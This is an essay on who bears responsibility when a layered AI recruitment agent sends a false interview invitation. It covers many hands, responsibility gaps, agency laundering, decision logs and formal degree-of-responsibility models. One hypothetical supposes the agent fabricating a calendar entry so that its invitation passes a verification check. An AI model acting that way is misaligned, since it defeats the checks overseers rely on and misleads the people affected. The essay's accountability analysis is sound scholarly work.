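# Responsibility for automated decisions in layered software, and what decision logs change

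## The claim and the terms it uses

An automated decision is one that software makes without a person deciding the individual case, such as which applicant gets an interview or whether a customer gets a refund. Developers usually assemble this software from parts that other firms supply, and each part hides most of its workings from the people who build on it. When a decision goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which contributor is responsible. Developers can keep a record of each step their software takes, and some believe this record settles who is responsible.

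In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a chat program to recruit nurses. The program offers a candidate an interview on Thursday at ten, but the language model inside the program generated that slot, and it isn't in the hospital's calendar. The candidate takes the morning off and travels to the hospital, where nobody expects her. The case is based on one line in The Working Prototype's *the legible agent*, an essay by a developer whose recruitment software conducts more than ten thousand interviews a week. The developer points out that a program that writes code can throw away a bad attempt and start again, but nobody can take back a message that a candidate has already read.

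### Four parties behind one message

The hospital setting is based on a test program that the same developer describes in The Working Prototype's *in character*. The program, "Maya", screens nurses over WhatsApp, may not promise pay or shifts, and hands qualified candidates to a nurse manager. Maya runs on GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore the *model supplier*, the firm that trains the model and offers it to others. The supplier can retrain its model to invent facts less often. It receives the text that the program sends to the model, but it cannot see the hospital's calendar and will probably never learn that a candidate turned up for nothing.

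Suppose the developers also used a framework, which is ready-made code for passing messages between a model and everything around it. LangChain and Pydantic AI are two common ones. The *framework maintainer* knows this code and can change its defaults, such as what happens when a calendar search fails. Maintainers usually don't see any of the conversations that run through their code.

The *agent team* connects the model to the framework, writes the instructions and adds the tools, which here are a calendar and a messaging service. It has the widest choice of remedies. It could forbid the program from naming any time, or add a few lines of ordinary code that check every proposed time against the calendar before a message goes out. But it cannot see how the model produces its text, and it may never have read the framework's code.

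The hospital is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the program on real people. Its staff know the calendar and meet the candidate in the lobby. They can require human approval for each invitation, or stop using the program, but they may know little about how it works. The agent team and the deployer may belong to different firms. For example, 404 Media's *AI Avatars Are Doing Job Interviews Now* describes Fairgo.ai, which uses AI agents to interview applicants for other companies.

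### Why engineers hide detail

Both the model and the framework are *abstraction layers*, pieces of software that others use through a simple interface without seeing how they work inside. Engineers hide the inner workings on purpose, and *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic statement of their reasons. It compares two ways of dividing up a small indexing program, which takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first in turn, and lists all the rotations in alphabetical order.

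The conventional division had a separate module (a separately written part) for each step of the work, such as reading, rotating and sorting. All the modules relied on the same arrangement of the text in memory, so changing that arrangement meant changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, only one module contained the details of how the program stored its lines. The others called a few of its functions to get a character or a word, so the same change affected only one module.

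Parnas called the principle information hiding. Designers list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and give each one to a module whose interface they choose "to reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". Separate groups can then write their modules with little need to consult each other, and a newcomer can study the system one module at a time. Parnas applied the rule strictly, calling it a design error that his own rotation module disclosed the order of its list, which other programmers did not need to know.

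Someone who uses such a layer knows what to ask for and what comes back, but not how the layer produced the result or, sometimes, when. Parnas designed his sorting module so that its users could not tell when the sorting happened. This does no harm in an index, but in the recruitment program a framework might drop the older half of a long conversation before the model reads it. An agent team that did not know this would look for the resulting fault in the wrong place.

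Yet the early advocates of modules expected them to make faults easier to find. Parnas described a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram", meaning a piece of work that somebody takes on. He opened his paper with a passage from a 1970 textbook by Gauthier and Pont, who promised that engineers could trace errors to specific modules. Tracing works best when each module has a precise specification and one module fails to meet its own. The invented slot is a harder case, because no specification lists the times that a language model may name. The framework may have worked exactly as documented, and each layer can meet its own standard while the message to the candidate is false.

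### The agent and its log

The recruitment program is an *agent*, a program in which a language model repeatedly reads its context and chooses an action, which ordinary code then carries out using software tools. The result is added to the context for the next round. The context is everything the model can read when it chooses, including the team's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier searches. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang that Anthropic first published in December 2024, describes agents as language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop".

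Schluntz and Zhang contrast agents with workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance. The programmer could require a calendar search before every invitation. In an agent, the model picks the next step, so it may skip the search, or run it and then write a message that doesn't reflect the result.

A *decision log*, which vendors usually call a trace, is a chronological record of what an agent received, produced and did. A log of the invented slot might read as follows.

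| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Candidate's message arrives, asking about Thursday |
| 14:02:08 | Framework sends the model the instructions (version 12) and the last nine messages |
| 14:02:10 | Model requests a calendar search for Thursday |
| 14:02:11 | Calendar service returns an error; framework passes an empty result to the model |
| 14:02:13 | Model produces an invitation for Thursday at 10:00 |
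| 14:02:14 | Messaging service delivers the invitation |

These six lines show that the offered time did not come from a calendar entry. The calendar service failed, the framework turned the failure into an empty answer, and nothing checked the model's invitation before it reached the candidate. The lines do not show why the model produced a time instead of an apology.

Commercial products record much of this. DigitalOcean's documentation page *How to Trace Agent Responses* (2025) lists a step-by-step timeline, processing times, identifiers, and the functions and knowledge bases the agent used. Customers have to switch on storage before they can view any traces, so a team that never did so would have none to consult after the candidate's complaint. UiPath, which sells automation software, recommends traces for audits as well as debugging, and OpenAI (2026) lists clear records among the things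 companies need for accountability when they use agents.

### Cause, blame, answering and paying

In everyday speech, "responsibility" covers several relations, and one can hold without the others. The loosest is causation. All four parties helped cause the wasted journey, because the message would not have gone out as it did without each one's contribution. The calendar service's failure also helped cause it.

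In the stricter, moral sense, a person or group has *responsibility* for an outcome when others can rightly praise or blame them for it. The framework maintainer might have helped cause the false invitation and still deserve no blame, for instance because the documentation warned that failed searches return empty results. Philosophers use the term *problem of many hands* for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

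*Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it does not always follow blame. For example, a rule could require the hospital to refund the candidate's fare even if nobody on its staff did anything wrong.

*Accountability* means answering for what one did. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from bad publicity to fines and civil remedies, where accountability overlaps with liability. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none are ever imposed, because without it the actor is merely providing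 information.

The agent team is held accountable in Bovens's sense if the hospital's head of recruitment calls it in, asks why nothing checked the invitation against the calendar, finds the answer poor and threatens to end the contract. If the team reads its own log, repairs the fault and tells nobody, even an honest repair doesn't count as accountability, because no forum has questioned the team. Bovens therefore argues that transparency is not the same as accountability, since information can be open to everyone without any particular forum examining it.

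A log can inform a forum but cannot replace one. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who includes in accountability establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to the conduct and building the capacity to sanction it. The six log lines provide good evidence of the facts and some evidence of the causes, but people have to supply the standards and the sanctions.

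A log provides *traceability*, the ability to link an outcome back to the components, settings and people that produced it. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, treat traceability as one part of transparency and distinguish it from intelligibility, which requires that someone can understand the information. A complete log that the hospital's staff cannot follow would provide traceability but not intelligibility.

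### What the essay claims

*The legible agent* probably dates from the spring of 2026. It draws on the experiment with Maya. The developer's account of that experiment describes OpenAI's purchase of the testing firm Promptfoo as recent, and OpenAI announced the purchase on March 9, 2026. The developer had tried LangChain and Pydantic AI and found that they put layers between a builder and the agent's decisions about real people. The essay recommends a plain loop in the builder's own code, and calls an agent "legible" if the builder can both trace every decision it made and understand why it made it.

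Software built on a framework can still be legible. The developer grants that serious teams use tracing products such as Logfire and LangSmith, but holds that most builders never do the extra work. One example in the essay is a customer-service agent with standard, gold and platinum tiers, where platinum customers reach a human sooner. In a hand-written loop, this rule is a line that anyone on the team can read, but in a layered system it may be scattered across configuration files and other people's code, so the team struggles to confirm that it runs at all. The developer wants the context to be just as visible, citing a test in which the format of the conversation history changed how often Maya stayed in role.

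The developer's moral conclusion is: "Opacity distributes responsibility. Legibility concentrates it." *Opacity* here means that a party cannot see how or where a decision was made, whatever the reason. The developer argues that when a decision happened somewhere among layers and defaults, nobody made it and nobody owns it. With a legible agent there is "no layer to point at", and the developer accepts every failure in those ten thousand weekly interviews as "mine".

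This is one developer's conviction, which the essay supports with personal experience and a few imagined cases. Other practitioners share the engineering complaint. In Anthropic's guide, Schluntz and Zhang warn that frameworks can obscure the text going into and out of the model, and they call wrong assumptions about the underlying code a common source of customer error. Ronacher (2025), a software developer, found that ready-made abstractions broke down once agents used real tools. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Ronacher prefers the model suppliers' own software kits because they leave the builder in control, though he allows that this might change once the field settles. These arguments are about debugging and control, so applying them to responsibility requires a further argument.

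The essay's version of that argument is weak in places. The developer reasons that the decision trace "leads back to code I wrote", but in an agent the model chooses the action, and no line of the team's code contains the words "Thursday at ten". Writing the loop by hand removes the framework but keeps the model, which is the most opaque layer.

Legibility also depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Legibility as a relationship* (MacIver, 2020) takes the term from James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* and measures it by how much work a particular party must do to understand a system. A loop that its builder can easily read may be completely illegible to the hospital, and the candidate will never see it.

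Owning a decision in the developer's sense also does not require anyone else to be present. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. The developer shows the virtue by calling the decision "mine", but a less scrupulous developer with an identical log could decline to do so.

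### What would count for and against it

The claim about opacity may concern what people deserve, how they actually blame one another, or whom the law holds responsible, and it could be true of one and false of another. It is supported if a party that could not have seen a decision is less responsible for it for that reason, or if observers blame each contributor less as layers are added. Developers disowning whatever happens in other people's code would also support it, as would lawsuits failing because the claimant cannot find the faulty layer. It is weakened where people blame one contributor regardless of the layers, or where a contract or statute names the responsible party in advance, whatever that party could see.

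The essay's developer writes of decisions that happen where builders "stopped looking", which suggests another objection. A team that could have looked and chose not to may deserve more blame than a team that had no way to look, so that kind of opacity would add to the team's responsibility.

The claim about legibility is stronger than the usual advice that records are useful, because it specifies that responsibility will concentrate on the agent team. Incidents would support it if investigators used a log to trace an outcome to the people who assembled the agent, and those people were then held responsible when they otherwise would not have been. Evidence against it would include logs that point to the model supplier or the deployer, logs that implicate several parties at once, as the six lines above arguably do, and logs that nobody outside the team is allowed to read.

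The agent team may also have been responsible all along, because it chose the model and left out the check. In that case, the log only makes its responsibility easier to prove. But a log can also make other parties responsible. If the hospital's managers had been reading it for months, had noticed earlier invented slots and had done nothing, the hospital would share the blame.

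## Philosophical arguments about shared and hidden decisions

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as organisations handed more of their work to computers, more harm would occur that nobody answered for. She attributed this to four barriers to accountability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), she and three colleagues concluded that the barriers still mattered and that machine learning had made them harder to overcome.

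Nissenbaum took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On this account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and their conduct was faulty. In her view, they are accountable when they step forward to answer for it. Each of the barriers to accountability she describes interferes with a different part of this.

### Four barriers to accountability

The problem of *many hands* is that when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell who caused it. Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels. First, no single person in a company makes all the development decisions. Second, separate groups write a program's modules, and some modules come from outside the company. Third, the finished program depends on other programs that may be unreliable. Fourth, the hardware is sometimes at fault. In the interview case, the event closest to the harm was the model writing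 an invitation for Thursday at ten. But people at different firms had made the decisions that mattered much earlier, when a maintainer let failed searches return empty results and the agent team left out a calendar check.

Cooper and colleagues add that many people contribute to the trained model itself. One group defines the task and collects the data, another chooses a type of model and trains it, and a third monitors how it behaves in use. Suppliers also build such models for general use, while each customer has a particular purpose, so it is hard to tell how far the supplier should have stated the limits of the model's use and how far the customer should have checked that it suited the job. Still, Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms from these models "an addressable technical challenge" and deny that the source is unknowable.

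*Bugs* obscure fault because developers often describe them as a natural hazard of any large program, which makes the harm look like bad luck. Cooper and colleagues point out that the errors people consider inevitable change over time. Once a tool can catch a certain kind of error, leaving that error in looks negligent. Machine learning has also added to the errors considered inevitable, since a statistical model will make some mistakes even if everyone built it well. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose developers can respond to any mistaken diagnosis by saying they expected some mistakes. An agent team could say the same about the invented slot, because language models sometimes produce false statements. That is a fair excuse for the model generating the false sentence, but a poor one for the message being sent, since a calendar check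 could have stopped it.

*Blaming the computer* means blaming something that cannot be responsible. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helps to cause the death but intends nothing. If the hospital tells the candidate that "the system" offered her the wrong time, the statement is true, but she may then stop asking questions. Cooper and colleagues describe subtler versions. A company may treat its program's error rate as a fact about the software, although people decided that the rate was acceptable. It may also blame a harmful result on the randomness that developers use in training.

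The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software firms claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in licences and terms of service. Cooper and colleagues add that firms cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to inspect their software. They also describe "the human user as scapegoat", a tactic they see in the response to accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. The agent team could treat a recruiter at the hospital this way by claiming that she should have compared every invitation with the calendar.

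These barriers make it hard to identify the people to blame or hold them accountable, but they do not imply that nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues say the barriers come from how firms produce software and how institutions adopt it, and are not necessarily essential to software itself. If so, opacity hides who is responsible but does not remove their responsibility, and the essay's claim that nobody owns a decision made among layers needs a stronger argument.

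### The responsibility gap

People traditionally hold the manufacturer or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what these machines will do, and so cannot be morally responsible or liable for it. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

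Matthias ties responsibility to control. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible as long as it behaves as its manual describes. If the brakes fail, the operator is excused because he no longer had enough control. A learning machine can change its own rules during use, so no manual fully describes it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, recount some of Matthias's examples. In one, a lift that adapts to patterns of use strands an executive on the way to a meeting. In another, a toy injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

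The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands can occur separately. If a single developer trained the model, wrote all the code and ran the hospital's recruitment, there would be no problem of many hands, but she might still be unable to predict what the model would write. If four firms built a recruitment program with fixed rules instead of a language model, they could have worked out, with enough effort, what it would do when the calendar failed, so there would be no gap in Matthias's sense. But each firm might have contributed so little that none was clearly at fault.

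Matthias's argument therefore supports the essay less than it seems to, because the unpredictability comes from the model, which a hand-written loop still contains. A log records events as they happen, so it cannot give anyone the foresight they lacked. If Matthias is right about language models, the developer who calls every failure "mine" is claiming blame that nobody deserves, even if the agent is easy to understand.

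He is probably wrong about the invented slot. His machines keep learning in use, whereas a language model usually stays the same between conversations unless its supplier changes it. People can also foresee a kind of error without foreseeing each instance. Nobody on the agent team could have predicted an invitation for that Thursday at ten, but anyone who had worked with language models could have predicted that one would sometimes offer a nonexistent time. The team also controlled whether such a message could go out. Rubel and colleagues reason similarly about the toy. They imagine a manufacturer that sold it without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler, and hold that the manufacturer has to account for that choice, whatever the toy learned later.

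Defenders of real gaps can accept all this and change the case. Suppose the team did check every proposed time against the calendar, and tested what happened when the calendar failed. The agent then created its own calendar entry for Thursday at ten, which nobody had seen it do before, so the invitation passed the check. The candidate still wasted her morning, even though everyone had taken reasonable care and the hospital had good reason to use the program because its staff were losing applications. A human recruiter who faked an entry to get past a check would deserve blame, but here software has taken the recruiter's place, and software cannot be blameworthy. The hospital did choose to use an agent, but that risk was reasonable, and blaming the hospital for taking it is different from blaming it for the faked entry.

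This is a good argument about blame, though Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such cases exist. Even when nobody is to blame, someone may still have to answer or pay. The hospital can still explain what happened and refund the fare. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms produced by many hands, under which the party best placed to prevent the harm compensates the victim even if nobody proves fault. Responsibility gaps also tend to close after the first incident, because a team that has seen an agent fake an entry can foresee that it may do so again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's gap as a matter of degree, in which people become less responsible as they lose direct control. This fits the range of cases better than a choice between full responsibility and none.

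### What each firm can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that developers now rent components that keep running on other firms' computers, and that each supplier retains control of its own part. They consider Nissenbaum's picture, in which a software vendor buys components and combines them into a finished product, out of date. In one of their examples, a home thermostat depends on a national weather service, which depends on thermometers that belong to other organisations. Data flows link these parties, and both the flows and the parties keep changing.

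Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how much of this chain any one firm can understand. They report that the companies selling access to AI models make few or no checks on who their customers are or what they intend. OpenAI might therefore not know that a particular request comes from a hospital's recruitment program. The hospital, in turn, may know the agent team but not which model it uses. The same company can also appear at several points in a chain. In one example that Cobbe and colleagues draw, a single firm provides the infrastructure for one AI service, sells a different AI service to another supplier and hosts the finished application.

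The horizon is a real excuse for some firms. The framework maintainer could not have noticed the false invitation, because it never saw the conversation. But the hospital's calendar was within the agent team's horizon, because the team had connected the program to it. Cobbe and colleagues say that even in a long chain, a single organisation may still be the right one to hold to account, but that finding out which one has become much less straightforward.

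Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, also want accountability to follow the supply chain. They would add end users to those who may be held accountable, because language models behave unpredictably in use. In the hospital case, end users could include the recruiters who rely on the program, but including the candidate, who only believed a message, would be unfair.

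### When opacity excuses

Rubel and colleagues say that to be morally responsible for an outcome, a person must have had some duty in the matter, and what they did must be a key part of the explanation. They must also have had the necessary capacities, which include being in a position to get the relevant information.

On this view, someone who did not know about a danger but could have found out does not automatically escape blame. The agent team may not have known that the framework turned a failed search into an empty result, but it could have found out by disconnecting the calendar for a minute and seeing what the program wrote. The framework maintainer had no comparable way to discover that the hospital's program sent invitations without a check.

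Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no software system is wholly inscrutable. People can understand a system through its design, by asking what its makers wanted it to do and why they built it that way. They can also study its inputs, outputs and effects. Anyone who deploys a system has decided that it is good enough for the purpose, and others can examine the reasons for that decision without knowing exactly how the system works inside.

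Kroll gives the example of online advertising, where companies measure in detail whether their advertising is profitable, yet it is hard to say why a particular person was shown a particular advertisement. He concludes that the companies' inability to explain individual cases is a design choice. He calls it malpractice when the people in control of a system apply inadequate technology. He also objects to treating bad outcomes as unforeseeable, because this excuses failures in advance. Doctors cannot foresee everything either, but the public still holds them to a standard of care.

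This argument is persuasive about the agent team, which decided how to test its program, and about the hospital, which decided to let the program talk to candidates. It is less persuasive across a chain of firms, because calling opacity a choice doesn't establish who made it. The hospital did not decide what OpenAI discloses about its models, but it did choose to use a product it couldn't inspect, and it can be asked to justify that.

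### Agency laundering

A party that remains responsible for a decision may be tempted to exploit opacity that makes it look innocent. Rubel and colleagues call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid angering the colleagues who teach it, the head leaves the decision to a committee whose members are known to oppose the subject. When the colleagues complain, the head replies that it was the committee's decision.

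Their definition has five conditions, and the hospital could meet all of them. Suppose its managers know the program often invents interview times, but keep it because it is cheap. They are responsible for inviting candidates (the first condition), they give the program a part in doing so (the second), and they present it as reliable (the third). When the candidate complains, they tell her the AI made a mistake, which obscures their part (the fourth). As a result, she never gets an account of why they kept using it (the fifth).

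Delegation can also be honest. A head of department who appoints a committee out of a commitment to democratic decisions owes colleagues an explanation for appointing it, and can give one. Rubel and colleagues draw the same distinction between two public bodies. Houston's school district dismissed teachers because of their scores in EVAAS, a statistical model. The district defended the model as a reliable measure of students' progress, but how much a class improves is different from how much its teacher contributed, so the dismissed teachers did not get a proper reason. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score only if other, independent factors supported the sentence. Judges therefore still had to give their own reasons, and Rubel and colleagues do not regard this as laundering.

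Companies can also use the responsibility gap to launder their agency. Rubel and colleagues say the toy's manufacturer does this if it responds to the injury by saying that the learning process was opaque and nobody could have anticipated it. In a related argument, a medical researcher writing in Undark (2026) says that granting AI agents legal personhood would make the excuse "the agent did it" official, and calls the result "responsibility laundering".

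The first of the five conditions is that the party is morally responsible. Laundering therefore always hides responsibility that exists, and every case of it counts against the claim that opacity leaves no one responsible for a decision.

### Choosing not to know

Rubel and colleagues briefly consider someone who sets up a system specifically to avoid accountability, which they call preemptive laundering. Builders who stop looking so that they can later plead ignorance add a second fault to the first. Refusing to keep a log for fear of what it might prove is the same kind of fault.

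Most cases are less clear, because good engineering can involve not knowing how other components work. Parnas's principle of information hiding is that programmers should not depend on the inner workings of each other's modules. Cobbe and colleagues note that much software relies on too many components for one person to account for all of it. An agent team can hardly have a duty to read every line of its framework.

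The team has a duty to find out how the program behaves in the situations where people will use it. Kroll's second way of understanding a system, through its inputs and outputs, requires no access to the code. The team can test what a candidate receives when the calendar is down without knowing how the framework handles errors. Opacity therefore excuses less than it first appears to, because a party that cannot see inside a layer can often still test it.

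How much testing a team owes depends on how much work the test takes and how much harm it might prevent. Disconnecting the calendar takes a few minutes, and a false invitation can cost a nurse a day's pay. A team that had already received complaints about missing interviews would have even less excuse for not looking. Kroll suggests that some inscrutability comes from laziness, which seems a lesser fault than a plan to escape blame. But a lazy team is still more blameworthy than one that tested the program carefully and missed something obscure.

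### Holding the organisation to account

The problem of many hands arises partly from looking for an individual to hold responsible. At the firm that built the agent, one engineer may have written the calendar search and another the messaging code, while a manager shortened the testing period. Perhaps none of them did enough to deserve blame for the wasted journey. But the firm did all of these things, and the hospital can demand an explanation from it.

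*Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (Johnson, 2022) describes accountability as a social practice in which a corporation, a government agency or a profession can be the one that must answer. When Volkswagen's emissions fraud came to light, regulators, customers, the press and the company itself agreed, without first working out which engineers were to blame, that the company owed an explanation. Johnson also cites a principle from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, that institutions are responsible for the decisions of the algorithms they use "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how those algorithms work. Under that principle, the hospital is responsible for the model's decisions even if it cannot explain how the model works.

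Johnson thinks the public debate has focused too much on the opacity of algorithms and too little on who must answer to whom. Bovens's definition describes existing practices in which both sides accept that the actor owes an explanation. Johnson adds that such practices must first develop. A company that refuses to explain itself may not have escaped accountability, because repeated public demands can help establish the obligation it denies.

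Treating each organisation as a single actor helps within firms more than between them. The hospital can answer for its managers, and the agent team's firm for its engineers. But the four parties behind the invitation have no common board or decision procedure, and nobody can apologise on behalf of all of them. Someone still has to decide which firm answers to the candidate. Cooper and colleagues note that a party can be chosen to answer because it can afford to pay, can explain what happened or holds a certain position, even if it did not directly cause the harm.

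Recent writing often treats the gap as something institutions could close. Matthias himself told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, observe that agents are already deleting databases, advising patients and generating legal documents while law and regulation are unprepared, and they propose actions to close the gap. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), which concerns code written by agents, recommends that organisations assign ownership of whole batches or systems. If these remedies could work, the vacuum described in these papers comes from missing rules and institutions. Matthias's original gap was more fundamental, because he thought no one could fairly be held responsible.

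### What a log changes

Suppose two agent teams build identical programs that lack a check, and both programs send a false invitation on the same morning. Only one team keeps a log. It would be strange to say that this team behaved worse. The log makes it easier to prove what the team did, but the team became responsible when it released a program without the check, and a record of later events cannot change that. If anything, the other team is more to blame, since keeping a log might have been part of taking proper care. The essay's developer seems to treat being responsible and being easy to identify as the same thing.

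A log is also incomplete evidence of who chose what. None of the six lines in the example is about the missing check, because a step that never happened leaves no entry. The log also has no line for the meeting where somebody decided the program was ready.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) discuss two proposals for broader records in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*. In his later work on traceability, Kroll calls for people to be able to understand a program's outputs through the process by which others designed and developed it, and he recommends structured logs as one tool among several. The second proposal, a framework called reviewability, would keep records from the decision to commission a system through its construction and use to any later investigation. Records like these could connect the missing check to the people who left it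 out.

Logs change who is responsible for later errors. Someone who reads the six lines on Thursday evening learns that a failed search can lead to an invented time. If the same thing happens to another candidate on Friday, that reader can't claim that they had no way of knowing. In the terms of Rubel and colleagues, the reader was in a position to get the relevant information because of the log.

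This applies to anyone who reads the log, including the hospital. If the agent team sends an extract to the framework maintainer, the maintainer learns that its default is causing trouble. Each party that reads the log shares responsibility for the next failure, so the log concentrates responsibility on the agent team only if the team is its sole reader.

Having access to a log is different from having read it. Nobody can study all the records from ten thousand interviews a week, so a team might reasonably miss a single odd line. A team that missed the same failure several hundred times is harder to excuse, particularly if checking the logs was part of somebody's job.

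### When explanations shift the blame

Lima and colleagues argue that the explanations software produces after a decision, such as a statement of which fact about an applicant counted most, may move blame away from the people who built the system. Supporters expect these explanations to help trace responsibility back to those people. The argument is therefore a more troubling objection to the hope that better information will identify who is responsible.

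People may place some of the blame on the algorithm. On one philosophical account, blaming someone partly means responding to the reasons behind their conduct. A program that appears to give reasons can therefore seem to deserve blame. It may also seem more intentional and more capable than an opaque program, and psychologists have linked both impressions to blame.

The person affected may be blamed too. Some explanations tell people what would have led to a different result, which suggests they had control over it. Lima and colleagues consider this control largely illusory. For example, a bank's program may tell applicants that they lacked enough collateral for a loan, which doesn't help those who can't get more. Designers also choose what an explanation includes, so they can emphasise the algorithm or the applicant and leave out their own decisions.

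The recruitment program could produce both effects with one apology to the candidate, such as "I offered you Thursday at ten because you asked about Thursday." The "I" makes the program sound like a careless recruiter, and the reason makes her question sound like the cause. The message mentions neither the failed calendar search nor the missing check.

Lima and colleagues drew on earlier studies of how people assign blame and ran no new experiment, so they did not show that adding an explanation shifts blame in practice. They also wrote about explanations for the people affected, while a decision log is mainly for engineers. But logs carry a similar risk. In the six-line example, the sentence about the false invitation has the model as its subject, and no entry mentions a person at the agent team, so a reader who looks only for the line where things went wrong will find the software rather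 than a person.

Lima and colleagues propose assigning duties to designers in advance. Before building a system, they argue, designers should ask whether it needs explanations at all, and they should prefer models that people can follow directly over ones that need an explanation afterwards. Designers should test any explanations on the people who will receive them, and might have to include a statement that the program has no intentions of its own. Lima and colleagues want the law to set the duties of designers, users and those affected, because they expect companies to use voluntary commitments to avoid regulation. They do not claim that designers are always the only ones responsible.

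Duties set in advance also make later blame easier to justify. If a designer agrees to ensure that a hiring program does not discriminate against women, and an audit finds that it favours men, the designer has failed in a duty it accepted. The hospital and the agent team could make a similar agreement about interview times. If it required the agent team to check each proposed time against the calendar, a log of an unchecked invitation would be evidence that the team had broken the agreement. If it instead required the hospital's recruiters to approve each invitation, the same log would count against the hospital.

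## Formal models of divided responsibility

A philosopher can argue that the agent team is more to blame than the framework maintainer without saying how much more. Computer scientists and economists have built models that quantify parts of the problem, such as how much one omission mattered, or how much care people take when nobody can tell their work apart. These numbers are no more reliable than the models' assumptions, and a small change in an assumption can reverse the result.

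### How much one omission matters

Under the simplest test of causation, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test gives odd results when more people act than the outcome needed. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, changing any single vote makes no difference, so no vote counts as a cause of the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some changes to the other votes, and give it a higher score the fewer changes that takes.

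An act's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is zero and each scores 1. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

Suppose three parties could have checked the invented interview slot and none did. The framework could have stopped the conversation when the calendar search failed, the agent team's code could have compared the time with the calendar, and a recruiter at the hospital could have reviewed each invitation before approving it. If any one of these checks would have stopped the message and kept the candidate at home, then each omission made the difference and scores 1.

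Now suppose the checks formed a chain. The framework had to report the calendar error, the agent team's code had to turn the report into a warning, and the recruiter had to act on the warning. When all three steps are missing, any one party's step would have helped only if the other two had also done theirs. Here k is 2, so each omission scores 1/3.

With ten layers, each omission would still score 1 if the checks were independent, even if the other nine were also skipped, but only 1/10 if the checks formed a chain. On this measure, adding layers dilutes responsibility only when the safeguards depend on one another.

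Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to describe fault tolerance, since in a robust system no component scores highly for the system's success. If all three independent checks had worked, each would score only 1/3 for stopping the message, because the other two would have had to fail before that check made a difference. Each party still has full responsibility for a failure under the same design.

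The scores for the three independent omissions add up to 3, so they are not shares and nobody could use them to divide the cost of the candidate's train fare. The scores also depend on what the modeller includes. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model that includes only the throws gives each child 1/2. A model that also includes whose rock hit the bottle gives Billy 0 and Suzy either 1 or 1/2, depending on which imagined alternatives the modeller allows. A decision log supplies this kind of detail, so it can remove a party from the list of causes.

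If the modeller includes the language model's false sentence, that sentence's degree of responsibility is 1 whether the checks were independent or chained, since a truthful sentence would have prevented the harm by itself. This doesn't show that OpenAI did anything wrong, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and they accept that moral judgement needs both. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refined definition that includes what is normal, because normality affects what people call a cause.

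### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern separately define a party's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility it should have expected to have for the outcome, given what it believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

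A record of which rifle was loaded would show who killed the prisoner, but each marksman's blame would remain 1/10, because blame depends on what he believed before he fired. If a decision log works like that record, it can place causal responsibility on one party without making that party more blameworthy than the rest.

The same method applies to the agent team's beliefs. Suppose the team left out its calendar check because it was 90% sure that the hospital's recruiters approved every invitation. If they did, an invented time would never reach a candidate, and the omission would score 0. If they didn't, and nobody else was checking, it would score 1. The team's degree of blame for an invented time that gets through is therefore 0.1. But if the team could have learned from one phone call to the hospital that nobody approved the invitations, its blame relative to what it should have known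 is 1.

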